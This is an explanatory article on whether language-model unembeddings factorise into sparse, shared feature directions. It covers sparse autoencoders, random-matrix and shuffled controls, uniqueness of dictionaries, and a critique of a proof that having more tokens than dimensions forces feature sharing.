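# Do language models build token unembeddings from shared feature directions?

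## What does it mean to factorise a token's unembedding?

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It works on tokens, which are words and word fragments from a fixed vocabulary, and at every position in a text it gives each token in the vocabulary a score. The scores depend on a table of vectors called unembeddings, one for each token. Some researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to explain how such networks work inside, claim that each of these vectors is a weighted sum of a few directions, that the same directions recur across many tokens, and that the directions stand for properties a person would recognise. On this view, the vector for "cats" is roughly an animal direction plus a plural direction plus a few more. Factorising a token's unembedding means writing it as a sum of this kind.

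Almost anyone with a computer can write down some such sum. Whether the sum describes how the model works is a much harder matter.

### From text to logits

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass a text through a stack of layers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps. The model looks up a starting vector for each token. Each layer then adds an update to the vector at each position, partly by drawing on earlier positions. After the last layer, the vector at the final position carries what the model has computed about the next token. This vector is the *hidden state*, h, and it has d numbers, where d is the *width* of the model.

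Before scoring, the model normalises the vector to a standard scale. It then multiplies the vector by a matrix and converts the result to probabilities (*A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, 2026). Here h always means the normalised vector.

That matrix is the *unembedding matrix*, W_U, also called the readout or the LM head. It has V rows, one for each token in the vocabulary, and d columns. The row for token t is the token's *unembedding*, w_t. To score the token, the model multiplies w_t and the hidden state entry by entry and adds the results, which gives their dot product. This score is the token's *logit*.

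logit_t = w_t · h

The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. It raises e (about 2.72) to the power of each logit, then divides each result by the sum of all the results. Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities, so adding the same amount to every logit changes nothing. A token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is e times as probable.

*Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the size of the unembedding matrix in Ministral-3-8B, an open model with about eight billion parameters, as 131,072 rows by 4,096 columns, or about 537 million numbers. In the standard case, a token's logit is just the dot product, so two tokens with identical unembeddings receive identical probabilities in every context. A few models add a further step. Google's Gemma 4 models, for example, pass each logit through a curve that flattens extreme values, which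 preserves the ranking of the tokens but changes their probabilities.

### Tied and untied embeddings

A model's *input embeddings* are the token vectors that it feeds into the first layer, and it uses the unembeddings to score candidate tokens after the last layer. Some models use one matrix for both, which is called *weight tying*. Press and Wolf recommended weight tying in *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models* (2016), where it improved the predictions of several kinds of language model and reduced the number of parameters.

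The saving matters most in small models. In *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) calculate that the two matrices make up over 73% of the smallest model in the open research family Pythia, but only about 9% of the 2.8-billion-parameter version. Practice follows this pattern. Qwen3 models with up to 4 billion parameters tie the matrices, and those with 8 billion or more keep them separate. Llama 3, OLMo 2 and DeepSeek-V3 also keep them separate. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama-3.2, Gemma-3 and SmolLM2 among the tied models.

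When a model has separate matrices for input embeddings and unembeddings, the two turn out quite different. Lopardo and colleagues compared each token's input embedding with its unembedding in an untied version of OLMo-1B, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average was 0.012. After they fitted the best linear map from one matrix to the other, it rose to 0.574, still only a moderate match. The single matrix in a tied version of the same model was closer to the untied model's unembeddings (0.719) than to its input embeddings (0.525). The two versions had different training data, which weakens the comparison a little, but a second pair of models gave the same ordering.

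Applying a finding about input embeddings to unembeddings requires further evidence. In a tied model, the shared matrix is mostly an output matrix, but some of its structure may serve the first layer.

### The equation

Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, write the claim as follows:

w_t = Σ α(t,f) d_f, summed over the features f in F_t

The vector d_f is a *feature direction*, a fixed vector that is a component of several unembeddings. The number α(t,f) is a *coefficient*, the weight of that direction in the unembedding of token t. F_t is the token's *feature set*, the features whose coefficient for t is not zero. The set of all m feature directions is the *dictionary*, and the number of features in a single token's feature set is the *sparsity*, k. The claim is substantive only if k is small compared with m, and m is far smaller than V. Saurez and colleagues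 argue that a model with many more tokens than dimensions must end up with unembeddings of this form, which needs separate examination.

No one expects the equation to hold exactly in a trained model. In practice there is a leftover vector, the *residual*, which the sum fails to explain:

w_t = Σ α(t,f) d_f + r_t

The attraction of the claim lies in what it does to the logit. Since the dot product of h with a sum is the sum of the dot products, the score falls into one term per feature:

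logit_t = Σ α(t,f) (d_f · h) + r_t · h

Each term is the product of a coefficient that depends only on the token and a projection, d_f · h, that depends only on the context. A large term therefore means the token has the feature and the hidden state points along it. If the directions carry meaning, the split gives reasons for a prediction.

### A worked example

A toy model of width three might have three feature directions: animal (1, 0, 0), country (0, 1, 0) and plural (0, 0, 1). Its vocabulary has three tokens, "cat", "cats" and "France". The unembedding of "cat" is twice the animal direction, that of "cats" is twice the animal direction plus the plural direction, and that of "France" is twice the country direction. Some text produces the hidden state h = (1.5, 0.2, 1), which points strongly towards animal, hardly at all towards country, and clearly towards plural.

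| Token | Unembedding | Animal term | Country term | Plural term | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (2, 0, 0) | 3.0 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 | 26% |
| cats | (2, 0, 1) | 3.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 72% |
| France | (0, 2, 0) | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 2% |

The logit for "cats" is exactly one higher than the logit for "cat". This difference comes entirely from the plural term, because the animal terms are equal. Both animal words have higher logits than "France" mainly because the hidden state has a projection of 1.5 on the animal direction and only 0.2 on the country direction.

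If we add "dog" to the vocabulary, these three directions give it the unembedding (2, 0, 0), the same as "cat", because it is an animal, singular and not a country. The two tokens would then have the same logit for every hidden state, so no text could make the model give "dog" a higher probability than "cat". Real models do give the two words different logits, so the dictionary needs more directions. These could be finer shared directions, such as a canine one that also serves "puppy" and "wolf", or a direction for "dog" alone.

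The hard part of the claim is how many directions this takes. At one extreme, seventeen yes-or-no features are enough to give each of Ministral's 131,072 tokens its own combination, because 2 to the power of 17 is 131,072. But such a model could score its tokens on only seventeen properties of a context, which is far too few for language. At the other extreme, a dictionary with one direction for each token reproduces every unembedding perfectly with k = 1, but the tokens share no directions. The claim is interesting only if there are far fewer directions than tokens.

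Sharing directions also constrains the logits. If "dogs" is "dog" plus the plural direction, with the same coefficient as in "cats", then the logit gap between "dog" and "dogs" equals the gap between "cat" and "cats" in every context. But a good model probably needs these gaps to differ after the words "it's raining cats and". Each such exception requires another direction, a different coefficient or a larger residual.

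### More directions than dimensions

The toy model already has three mutually perpendicular directions, the most that three dimensions allow, so a canine direction has to overlap with at least one of them. Suppose the canine direction is (0, 0.6, 0.8) and "dog" takes it with coefficient 1. The unembedding of "dog" becomes (2, 0.6, 0.8), and with the same hidden state its logit rises from 3.0 to 3.92, almost level with "cats", although nothing in the context concerned dogs. The extra 0.92 comes mostly from the plural signal, which leaks into the canine direction through their overlap. This leakage is called *interference*, and the arrangement that causes it is *superposition*, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. Superposition is useful when features are sparse, meaning that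 few are active at once, because most of the possible interference then never occurs. The effect of interference also depends on how the features are read. Shi and colleagues give the example of three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. When one feature is active, the other two get negative readings, and a decoder that sets negative values to zero recovers the right answer exactly. An unembedding matrix has no such filter, so any interference goes straight into the logits.

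Real models have more tokens than unembedding dimensions, yet the tokens' unembeddings overlap little. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, normalised the rows of W_U in four model families and found that the average squared overlap between rows falls roughly as 1/d, where d is the model's width. At a width of 4,096, this means a typical overlap of about 1/64. This result does not show whether tokens share feature directions, because random vectors would also have an average squared overlap of 1/d, and the analysis treats each token as a feature in its own right.

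### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions

Researchers have to learn the feature directions from the matrix itself, usually with a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small network that learns to rebuild each vector from a few directions in a learned dictionary. Most SAEs are trained on hidden states from a large body of text, but He and colleagues train theirs on the rows of W_U. They first subtract the average row from each unembedding. In an ordinary model this doesn't change the output probabilities, because it shifts every logit by the same amount and softmax cancels the shift. They then scale what remains to a standard length. An encoder computes one number for each direction in the dictionary, sets the negative numbers to zero and keeps only the k largest. A decoder multiplies each remaining number by its direction and adds up the results. Training adjusts the encoder and the directions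 together until the rebuilt rows are close to the originals, with an extra penalty in this case for errors in the top token's logit.

The researcher chooses both m and k before training starts. An SAE therefore finds a good dictionary of a given size, and that size is not evidence of how many features the model has. The count also depends on whether coefficients can be negative. *AbsTopK* (2025), a paper on SAEs for hidden states, points out that the sign of a coefficient can carry meaning, so one direction can separate "king" from "queen" by pointing towards one and away from the other. An encoder that discards negative values needs two directions for the same contrast.

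### Four separate claims

The sentence "unembeddings are sparse sums of shared, meaningful features" combines four claims, and evidence for one may not support the others.

*Fit* is the claim that sparse sums come close to the actual unembeddings. The usual measure is *explained variance*, the share of the variation among the unembeddings that the sums reproduce. A high value means little unless we also know m and k, because a dictionary with one direction per token can reproduce every unembedding exactly.

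*Sharing* is the claim that many tokens' unembeddings use the same directions, and that there are few such directions relative to the size of the vocabulary. One could show this without knowing what any direction represents. For example, a compression scheme might reuse the same building blocks for many tokens even if no block means "plural".

*Meaning* is the claim that a direction corresponds to a property people can name, and that they can use the name to predict which tokens have a large coefficient. Plausible labels are weak evidence for this claim. Shi and colleagues cite work in which SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

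*Use* is the claim that the model's predictions depend on the directions. A first check is the *replacement test*, which puts the reconstructed matrix in place of W_U and measures whether the predictions stay the same. They may change even when the fit is good. He and colleagues rebuilt the unembeddings of Gemma-4-E2B with 83% of the variance explained, but the new matrix kept the model's top token on only 33% of hidden states. A small error in a row can greatly change the predictions if it lies along directions in which hidden states are large.

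Passing the replacement test also doesn't show that the model uses the parts, because any sufficiently exact reconstruction passes, whatever its parts. Pushing the hidden state h along d_f and measuring the change in logits adds little evidence. As Saurez and colleagues note, adding a multiple of d_f to h changes the logit of token t by that multiple of w_t · d_f. This is as true of a random direction as of a plural one. Evidence of use has to come from the hidden states that real texts produce. If the model uses a plural direction, h should move along it when the text calls for a plural, and this movement should raise the logit of "cats" relative to that of "cat".

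## When does a factorisation say more than is true of any matrix?

The rows of any matrix, even a random one, can be written as weighted sums of shared directions. If the dictionary contains the rows themselves, each sum needs only one term. Neither fact is evidence about language, so a factorisation of a trained W_U is informative only to the extent that it is better than the best factorisation of a random matrix.

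### Two factorisations that always work

Singular value decomposition finds d perpendicular directions for any matrix with d columns and writes every row exactly as a weighted sum of them. In Ministral-3-8B this gives 4,096 directions for 131,072 tokens, and every token shares all of them. But almost no coefficient is zero, so k equals d. The directions aren't special either, since any d vectors that span the space, including random ones, also give an exact weighted sum for every row.

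The opposite extreme, as before, is one direction per token, with k = 1 and no sharing.

An exact factorisation of a full-rank W_U also needs a dictionary of at least d directions. Sums of m directions span at most m dimensions, so if m is smaller than d, the rebuilt matrix cannot have full rank, and the hidden state could move in at least d − m dimensions without changing any logit. The claim is non-trivial only if m is still far below V and k is far below d. In Ministral, V is 32 times d, so m can be at least d and still be far below V.

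A count of stored numbers combines the two conditions. The dictionary takes m·d numbers and the coefficients take k·V, while the matrix itself takes V·d. The relative cost is

(m·d + k·V) / (V·d) = m/V + k/d

and the factorisation saves space only if this is below 1. For Ministral, 16,384 directions with k = 256 cost 12.5% plus 6.25%, or about 19% of the original. The positions of the non-zero coefficients also take space. At 14 bits per position and 16 bits per number, they raise the total to about 24%.

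SAE researchers often use much larger dictionaries. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) trains SAEs on hidden states with 32 directions per dimension and describes this as standard. At Ministral's width that would be 131,072 directions, one per token, and the factorisation would be larger than the matrix it is meant to compress.

### How well sparse sums fit noise

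Suppose a row consists of d independent draws from the normal distribution and the dictionary is the d coordinate axes, so neither is trained. The best approximation of the row as a sum of k terms keeps the k coordinates with the largest absolute values and drops the rest.

Let p = k/d be the share of coordinates kept, and let t be the cutoff that a normal variable exceeds in absolute value with probability p. Each coordinate has an average energy, or squared size, of 1. With φ for the normal density, the energy above the cutoff is

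2 ∫ x² φ(x) dx, from t to infinity, = p + 2tφ(t)

The term p is the share of energy that k coordinates picked at random would capture, and 2tφ(t) is the gain from picking the largest. At a width of 4,096 and k = 256, p is 6.25%, t is about 1.86 and the gain is about 26%, so the 256 largest coordinates capture about 32% of the energy of pure noise. For long rows, the formula describes nearly every row, not just the average. *Compressible Distributions for High-dimensional Statistics* (Gribonval, Cevher and Davies, 2011) proves that the share of energy lost settles at a fixed value as the vector grows.

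This floor is higher if the draws have heavier tails, because a few large coordinates then hold more of the energy. Gribonval and colleagues analyse the Laplace distribution, which produces very large values more often than the normal distribution. The draws are still independent, so the tokens have no features in common.

A learned dictionary can do better than the coordinate axes even on noise. *Sparse Linear Representation* (Jeong and Kim, 2009) limits the possible improvement by giving a lower bound on the average error of any dictionary of a given size on vectors that point in random directions. The bound comes from counting the possible selections of k directions. The result is for large dimensions, so the figures in the last column, for m = 32d, are approximate.

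| Width d | Share kept, k = 256 | Normal noise, coordinate axes | Laplace noise, coordinate axes | Ceiling for any dictionary of 32d directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 25% | 72% | 84% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 12.5% | 50% | 66% | 90% |
| 4,096 | 6.25% | 32% | 48% | 70% |

With k fixed at 256, a given explained variance can be more impressive in a wide model than in a narrow one. At a width of 1,024, a good dictionary can explain 80% of the variance in noise. At a width of 4,096, a dictionary that was not fitted to the particular rows cannot explain that much. The maximum at that width is lower still for a smaller dictionary, at about 61% with 16,384 directions.

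Saving space does not show structure either, because a sparse dictionary can capture more energy than a dense factorisation of the same size even when the matrix is random noise. On normal noise with Ministral's dimensions, the coordinate axes with k = 256 take up about 9% as much space as the full matrix, not counting the positions of the coefficients, and capture 32% of the energy. A dense factorisation of that size has about 370 directions and captures about 12%.

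### Choosing a control matrix

The ceiling assumes that the dictionary was chosen without using the rows. An SAE usually trains on the rows it reconstructs, and with enough directions it can memorise them. The only safe comparison is with an SAE trained on a control matrix of the same shape, using the same m, k and training procedure. Without the control's score, we can conclude little from an explained variance such as He and colleagues' 83%.

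Plain normal noise is too weak a control, because trained unembeddings don't spread evenly over the available dimensions. If most of their variance lies along a few hundred directions, sparse sums will fit them well for that reason alone. A better control is normal noise with the same covariance as W_U, which means it varies as much as W_U does along each direction.

Such a control still has no heavy tails. To keep those as well, one can rotate W_U to its principal axes and then shuffle each column separately among the tokens. Each column keeps its values, but the coordinates in a row now come from unrelated tokens. If an SAE fits the real matrix much better than the shuffled one, the advantage must come from the way coordinates combine within tokens. Shared features would produce this kind of structure, but so would clusters of near-duplicate tokens, such as "cat" with and without a leading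 space.

A more direct test of sharing is to train an SAE on the unembeddings of 90% of the tokens and use it to reconstruct the other 10%. An animal direction learned from "cat" and "horse" should help reconstruct "dog", while a direction that served only one training token would not help with new tokens. The ceiling applies here as well, since the dictionary was not fitted to the held-out rows.

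### What the model's predictions leave open

Many different unembedding matrices give exactly the same predictions. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes two changes that leave every probability the same. One multiplies every hidden state by an invertible matrix A and every unembedding by the inverse transpose of A, which leaves all the dot products unchanged. The other adds the same vector b to every unembedding, which shifts all the logits equally.

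If the equation for w_t holds exactly, a change of basis makes little difference. The feature directions change along with the unembeddings, but the coefficients, the feature sets and k stay the same. A change of basis matters more if there is a residual, because it alters lengths, including the residual's.

For example, suppose an unembedding is (3, 1) and a dictionary reconstructs it as (3, 0). The residual is (0, 1), which has 1 of the 10 units of squared length, so the reconstruction captures 90%. If we triple the second coordinate of every unembedding and divide the second coordinate of every hidden state by three, the predictions don't change. But the unembedding is now (3, 3) and the residual is (0, 3), so the same reconstruction captures 50%.

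Explained variance therefore describes a matrix in a particular basis. A trained model comes in one basis, which the normalisation step or the training algorithm may favour, but its predictions don't depend on that basis. An SAE trained to reduce squared error may also learn different directions after a change of basis.

One measure of error is the same in every basis. It is the average square of r_t · h, the amount by which the residual changes the logit of token t, over hidden states from real text. Other proposals use a principle to choose a basis. One is the causal inner product, which defines lengths and angles for unembeddings. Hu and colleagues choose a basis for hidden states by rescaling them until their spread is equal in all directions. This moved the typical angle between the hidden states of unrelated entities from well away from 90 degrees to about 90. That is weak evidence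 that the new basis is the right one, because equalising the spread of a set of vectors almost guarantees this result.

The freedom to add b causes a different difficulty. If all the unembeddings have a large vector in common, one direction with the same coefficient for every token captures most of the energy and contributes nothing to any prediction. Subtracting the average row removes it. (In Gemma 4 models the common vector does matter, because their flattening curve acts before softmax.)

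But subtracting the average also makes a sparse, nonnegative code dense and gives it many negative coefficients. Suppose a fifth of all tokens have the plural direction with coefficient 1 and the rest don't have it. After the subtraction, the plural tokens have a coefficient of 0.8 and every other token has −0.2. The usual remedy is to have the decoder learn a constant vector and add it to every sum, which puts the average back.

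If coefficients can be negative, reversing the signs of a direction and all its coefficients leaves their product unchanged, so it is arbitrary whether the direction means "plural" or "singular". Requiring non-negative coefficients removes this ambiguity but makes m larger.

### When is there one right dictionary?

Jeong and Kim remark that when the aim is only to approximate a vector, there is no true representation, and a good dictionary should allow several representations of about equal quality. The claim that language models build unembeddings from shared feature directions requires more than a good approximation. If the unembedding of "cats" is an animal direction plus a plural direction, no other set of directions should represent it equally well.

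Even when the dictionary is known, a vector can equal more than one weighted sum of dictionary vectors. Any d + 1 vectors in d dimensions are linearly dependent, so some weighted sum of them is zero. Moving half of the terms to the other side gives two different sums, of roughly d/2 terms each, for the same vector. In *Performance Bounds on Sparse Representations Using Redundant Frames*, Akçakaya and Tarokh construct a dictionary that reaches this limit, so every sum of up to d/2 terms is unique, which is 2,048 terms at a width of 4,096.

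Guarantees for ordinary dictionaries require much stricter conditions. Hu and colleagues define the *atoms* of a set of hidden states as nearly perpendicular vectors such that every hidden state is a sum of at most k of them. They prove that each sparse sum is unique if the largest overlap between two atoms of unit length is below 1/(2k − 1), which is about 0.002 for k = 256. The Welch bound, a standard result in geometry, implies that among 16,384 unit vectors in 4,096 dimensions, at least one pair must overlap by 0.0135 or more, so the guarantee can cover sums of at most 37 terms. Longer sums may still be unique in practice, but this theorem doesn't establish it.

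The definition takes the dictionary as given. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, ask whether a different dictionary could replace it. They require that coefficients be non-negative and that no combination of up to 2k directions nearly cancel. They prove that if such a dictionary describes every representation exactly, and its features occur in enough combinations, no other dictionary of this kind can use fewer features per input. A dictionary with fewer directions must use at least twice as many features for some inputs.

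No vocabulary can satisfy the theorem's condition on combinations when k is 2 or more, because it requires every set of k features to occur together in infinitely many different proportions. This is reasonable for texts, which are unlimited in number, but a model has a fixed list of tokens. Even one example of each pair would be too many, since 16,384 features form about 134 million pairs, roughly a thousand times the number of tokens in Ministral. The condition is sufficient but may not be necessary, so unembeddings could still have a unique dictionary, though the theorem gives no reason to expect one.

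### Can training find it?

An SAE may miss the right dictionary even when one exists. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini et al., 2025) gives a small example with two true directions, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and an SAE that has two directions but can use only one at a time. The SAE can settle into a state where its first direction activates for both features and reconstructs each as (½, ½), while its second direction never activates. In the toy model, this corresponds to learning a single "animal or country" direction. The error is large, but changing only the encoder or only the decoder doesn't reduce it unless the change is big enough to alter which features activate which direction.

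Their analysis also shows that when the SAE has more directions than there are true features, many solutions have zero error under their approximation of the loss, and some of these contain none of the true directions. The approximation holds when each of n features is present with probability at most 1/n, which gives an average of at most one feature per input. Unembeddings with several features each are outside that range, so the result suggests that the same failure could occur with them but doesn't predict that it will.

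In an experiment closer to the case of interest, Korznikov and colleagues generated 100-dimensional vectors from 3,200 known random directions, with an average of 20 active in each vector. They gave four types of SAE the correct m and sparsity. When all features were equally common, three of the four explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the true directions. BatchTopK, one of these three, matched only 3. The fourth, TopK, which selects coefficients as He and colleagues' encoder does, recovered 99.9% of the directions.

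By the formula for noise, the coordinate axes alone capture 65% of the energy of normal noise when the 20 largest of 100 coordinates are kept. The three failed SAEs captured 67%, only slightly more, so this comparison would have given reason to doubt them.

Results were worse when some features were much rarer than others, as they surely are in language. All four types then explained about 71%, but TopK recovered only 43% of the directions and the other three recovered between 7% and 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. On this evidence, TopK is still the best choice for unembeddings. But a generator of synthetic vectors can supply as many examples as the SAE needs, whereas a rare feature may occur in only a handful of a model's tokens.

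When the true directions are unknown, one can check whether different SAEs find the same features. Peng and colleagues prove, under further conditions, that larger dictionaries should recover more of the true features, starting with the most common. They tested this on two models that turn whole texts into vectors. About 70% of the features in SAEs with 4,096 directions had matches in every larger SAE they trained, up to 131,072 directions. Between SAEs trained on different collections of text, 26% to 59% of the features matched, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis, a dense method.

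The same check would work on W_U, but it needs a control. Agreement between SAEs of different sizes shows that some directions are special in the data, but these need not be shared features. For example, if the entries of a random matrix are drawn independently from a heavy-tailed distribution, the coordinate axes are special, and SAEs of different sizes could all learn them.

Hu and colleagues report that the atoms they find in three models' hidden states explain 99.9% of the variance. Whenever they added more vectors, they needed a larger dictionary to get a good fit, which they take to mean that more data contain more atoms. But a dictionary that was memorising individual vectors would also have to grow, which is why a low ratio of m to V matters so much for unembeddings.

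### Interpretable features in random networks

Evidence that directions are meaningful is usually an average score over many features, and such averages can be high even for models that have learned nothing. An individual direction can be more convincing if its strongest tokens are, for example, "cats", "dogs" and "horses", because it is hard to believe that chance put them together.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on the hidden states of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They did the same for copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of matching mean and variance. To score a feature, they had a language model describe it from example texts. They then gave the model texts with some tokens marked and had it judge, from the description alone,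 which marks were correct.

In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped. They differed more in small models. Scores fell to about chance only in another control, which gave every occurrence of a token a new random input embedding.

That control helps to explain the result. A random network still gives every occurrence of "trainers" the same starting vector, so one feature can respond only to that word, and "the word trainers" describes such a feature very well. Heap and colleagues found that features from randomised models mostly responded to one token or a few, whereas features from trained models became less tied to single tokens in later layers. The paper's original title was *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, and the new one fits the evidence better. The paper claims that the average score fails to show SAEs finding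 more in trained models, not that they find nothing more there.

The finding doesn't carry over to unembeddings unchanged, because an SAE on W_U takes no text as input and nothing in a random W_U connects "cats" with "dogs". But tests of meaning on unembeddings have a closely related weakness. A direction used only by the token "dog" would get a perfect label and raise the average score for meaning, even though no other token shares it. These tests should leave out such directions or report them separately.

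Heap and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment on vectors of single words. They trained SAEs on GloVe vectors, which are built from counts of how often words occur near each other, and on Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance. At equal sparsity, the SAEs fitted the GloVe vectors better than the noise, but the gap was smaller than for artificial data built from sparse features. The word vectors therefore had sparse structure, but the SAEs achieved a good part of the same fit on noise.

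Korznikov and colleagues add a control that keeps the trained model and restricts the SAE. In one version, the dictionary directions stay fixed at their random starting values. In another, they can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with those values. On hidden states from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, the restricted SAEs came close to ordinary ones: 0.79 against 0.85 in explained variance, 0.87 against 0.90 in automated interpretability, and 0.73 against 0.72 in a test of editing facts. The fixed directions are the cleaner control, because a cosine of 0.8 leaves 36% of a direction's squared length free to point anywhere, which in thousands of dimensions is enough to line up quite well with a real feature.

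### Controls for the four claims

Each of the four claims can fail while the others look sound, and each needs its own comparison.

| Claim | Control | Result that would support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Fit | The same SAE, with the same m and k, on normal noise with the covariance of W_U and on W_U with its principal columns shuffled | Clearly higher explained variance on W_U than on either control |
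| Sharing | Rebuilding of tokens held back from training, for W_U and for the shuffled matrix | With m far below V, a better fit to the held-back tokens of W_U, and many tokens per direction |
| Meaning | The same labelling procedure on directions from a control matrix and on frozen random directions, without directions that serve one token | Labels that predict which new tokens have large coefficients, far better than the controls' labels do |
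| Use | Replacement of W_U by a different reconstruction with equal logit error, and removal of random directions with equally large terms | On real text, removal of a feature's terms that changes predictions where the context calls for the feature, and more than removal of random terms does |

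## Does having more tokens than dimensions force tokens to share feature directions?

A language model has far more tokens than dimensions, but tens of thousands of tokens can still have nearly separate directions in a few thousand dimensions. The shortage of dimensions does limit what a model can predict. Saurez and colleagues argue that it also makes shared feature directions unavoidable, but their proof doesn't establish this. If it did, we would know before decomposing any matrix that the unembeddings have common parts, and we would only need to find out what those parts are.

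### The proposition and its proof

Their Proposition 3.8 has three conditions: a token's logit is the dot product of its unembedding and the hidden state, each context activates only a few of all possible features, and multiple tokens share semantic attributes. According to the proposition, if these conditions hold and the number of tokens V is much larger than the number of dimensions d, the optimal representation has the form w_t = Σ α(t,f) d_f, with far fewer feature directions d_f than tokens.

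The proof uses a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and a width of about 4,000, and has four steps:

1. **Dimension limit.** At most d unembeddings can be perpendicular to each other. The remaining V − d tokens must share directions with others, which can cause interference.
2. **Interference cost.** Sharing a direction does harm when both tokens are relevant in the same context, because the hidden state can't change their logits independently along that direction. If features are sparse, this rarely happens.
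3. **Comparison of two strategies.** One direction per token would need V dimensions, which the model doesn't have. Shared features need fewer dimensions and cause little interference, so their total cost is lower.
4. **Invariance.** The logit is then a sum of terms α(t,f)(d_f · h), so the model must encode each feature along a fixed direction that is the same in every context.

The conclusion, read literally, is true of any matrix with V much larger than d, because it doesn't limit the number of features per token. In the proof, however, Saurez and colleagues describe each token as a sparse combination of features, and that version of the claim is the one worth testing.

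### Room for 50,000 directions

At most 4,000 vectors can be mutually perpendicular in 4,000 dimensions, but unembeddings don't have to be perpendicular. A token can be the top prediction as long as some hidden state gives it a higher logit than every other token.

*Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) proves that two dimensions are enough to give any token a probability close to 1, whatever the vocabulary size V. The proof places the unembeddings at distinct points on a circle of radius 1 and makes the hidden state h a positive multiple of w_t, the unembedding of token t. The logit of token t is then the length of h. Every other token has a smaller logit, because its logit is that length times the cosine of the angle between its unembedding and w_t. Lengthening h therefore raises the probability of token t from 1/V to arbitrarily close to 1.

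No sparse dictionary much smaller than the vocabulary fits these unembeddings. They are two-dimensional, so a sum of two feature directions isn't sparse. If each token uses only one direction, two tokens can share it only if they are at exactly opposite points.

The circle would be impractical for a real model. With 50,000 evenly spaced tokens, neighbouring unembeddings are 0.0072 degrees apart, and h must have a length of about 670 million to give one token a probability of 99%. This problem disappears at the width the proof assumes.

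Suppose we draw 50,000 random vectors of length 1 in 4,000 dimensions. For any one pair, the probability that the cosine exceeds ε in absolute value is at most 2·exp(−dε²/2). There are V(V − 1)/2 pairs, or about 1.25 billion. The probability that at least one pair exceeds ε can't be larger than the sum of the probabilities for all the pairs, which is known as the union bound:

P(some |cos| > ε) ≤ V² · exp(−dε²/2)

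For ε = 0.11, the right-hand side is about 0.08, so at least 92% of such draws have no pair with a cosine above 0.11. For ε = 0.10, the right-hand side is above 1, so it doesn't limit the probability. The exact distribution of the cosine gives a tighter bound of about 0.29, so most draws also have no pair with a cosine above 0.10. A typical pair has a cosine of about 0.016.

In such a draw, any two token vectors are more than 83 degrees apart. A hidden state of length 17.5 in the direction of w_t gives token t a probability of at least 99%, even if every other token's vector overlaps with w_t by the full 0.11. The vectors are random, so no feature connects "cat" with "dog".

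The proof's definition of sharing obscures this possibility. Under that definition, two tokens share a direction d if both of their unembeddings have non-zero projections onto d. Even tokens with perpendicular unembeddings therefore share directions, because (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have non-zero projections onto (1, 1). This kind of overlap doesn't imply that the unembeddings have a common component that stands for a property.

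Contexts often make a large group of tokens likely, as "She bought three" does for plural nouns. If unembeddings are random directions, the simplest way to raise the logits of n tokens together is to point h along the sum of their unembeddings. When each of these tokens gets a signal of 1 from its own unembedding, the overlaps add noise of typical size √(n/d) to every logit in the vocabulary. For 100 tokens the noise is about 0.16, but for 4,000 tokens it is as large as the signal. If plural nouns instead shared a single direction, pointing h along it would raise all their logits at once.

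A better choice of h can reduce the noise. *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens* (Basri and Jacobs, 2026) proves that even a random output matrix can give accurate probabilities for a fairly large number of top tokens. Still, groups of tokens that rise and fall together are a much better reason for sharing feature directions than the shortage of perpendicular directions. Such groups are a fact about language that appears in the proof's conditions, but the proof doesn't use it as a reason for sharing.

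### Does sharing cost less?

Saurez and colleagues give the cost of interference between two tokens that share a direction d as

cost(t₁, t₂) ∝ P(both relevant in c) · |w_t₁ · d| · |w_t₂ · d|

They don't derive this formula from the training loss, and it seems to penalise the wrong cases. It penalises sharing most between tokens that appear in the same contexts. These tokens often have similar meanings, so they are the ones that should share directions according to the proposition. After "She fed the", both "cat" and "dog" are plausible, so a direction that raises both is useful. Sharing is more harmful when only one of the tokens is relevant, because the context then raises an irrelevant token too. This happened in the toy model, where a plural signal leaked into "dog".

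Sparsity limits the harm from interference only if something filters out small false signals, and softmax does this only partly. A token whose logit is 10 below the top token's has about 1/22,000 of its probability. That is negligible for one token, but 50,000 such tokens would together have more than twice the top token's probability.

In the proof's example, "cat" and "France" interfere little because "mammal" and "European" are rarely both prominent in a context. Since "cat" isn't European and "France" isn't a mammal, any overlap between their unembeddings comes from overlap between two different feature directions. The example helps explain how a model can have more features than dimensions, but not why several tokens should share a feature direction.

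Saurez and colleagues then compare strategies by adding the number of directions to the interference, but they give no formula for the total and no rate for trading one against the other. They never minimise this total, so they can't show that any representation is optimal. They compare only two strategies. They reject one direction per token because V perpendicular directions don't fit, but they allow the shared features to interfere. If we allow one direction per token the same interference, the random arrangement is feasible too.

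The proof also assumes that there are far fewer features than tokens. According to the proof, the shared strategy has the lower cost when features are sparse and |F| ≪ |V|. But the small number of features is part of what the proposition is supposed to prove. The proof doesn't rule out that language needs 40,000 features, which would give the shared strategy ten times as many directions as dimensions.

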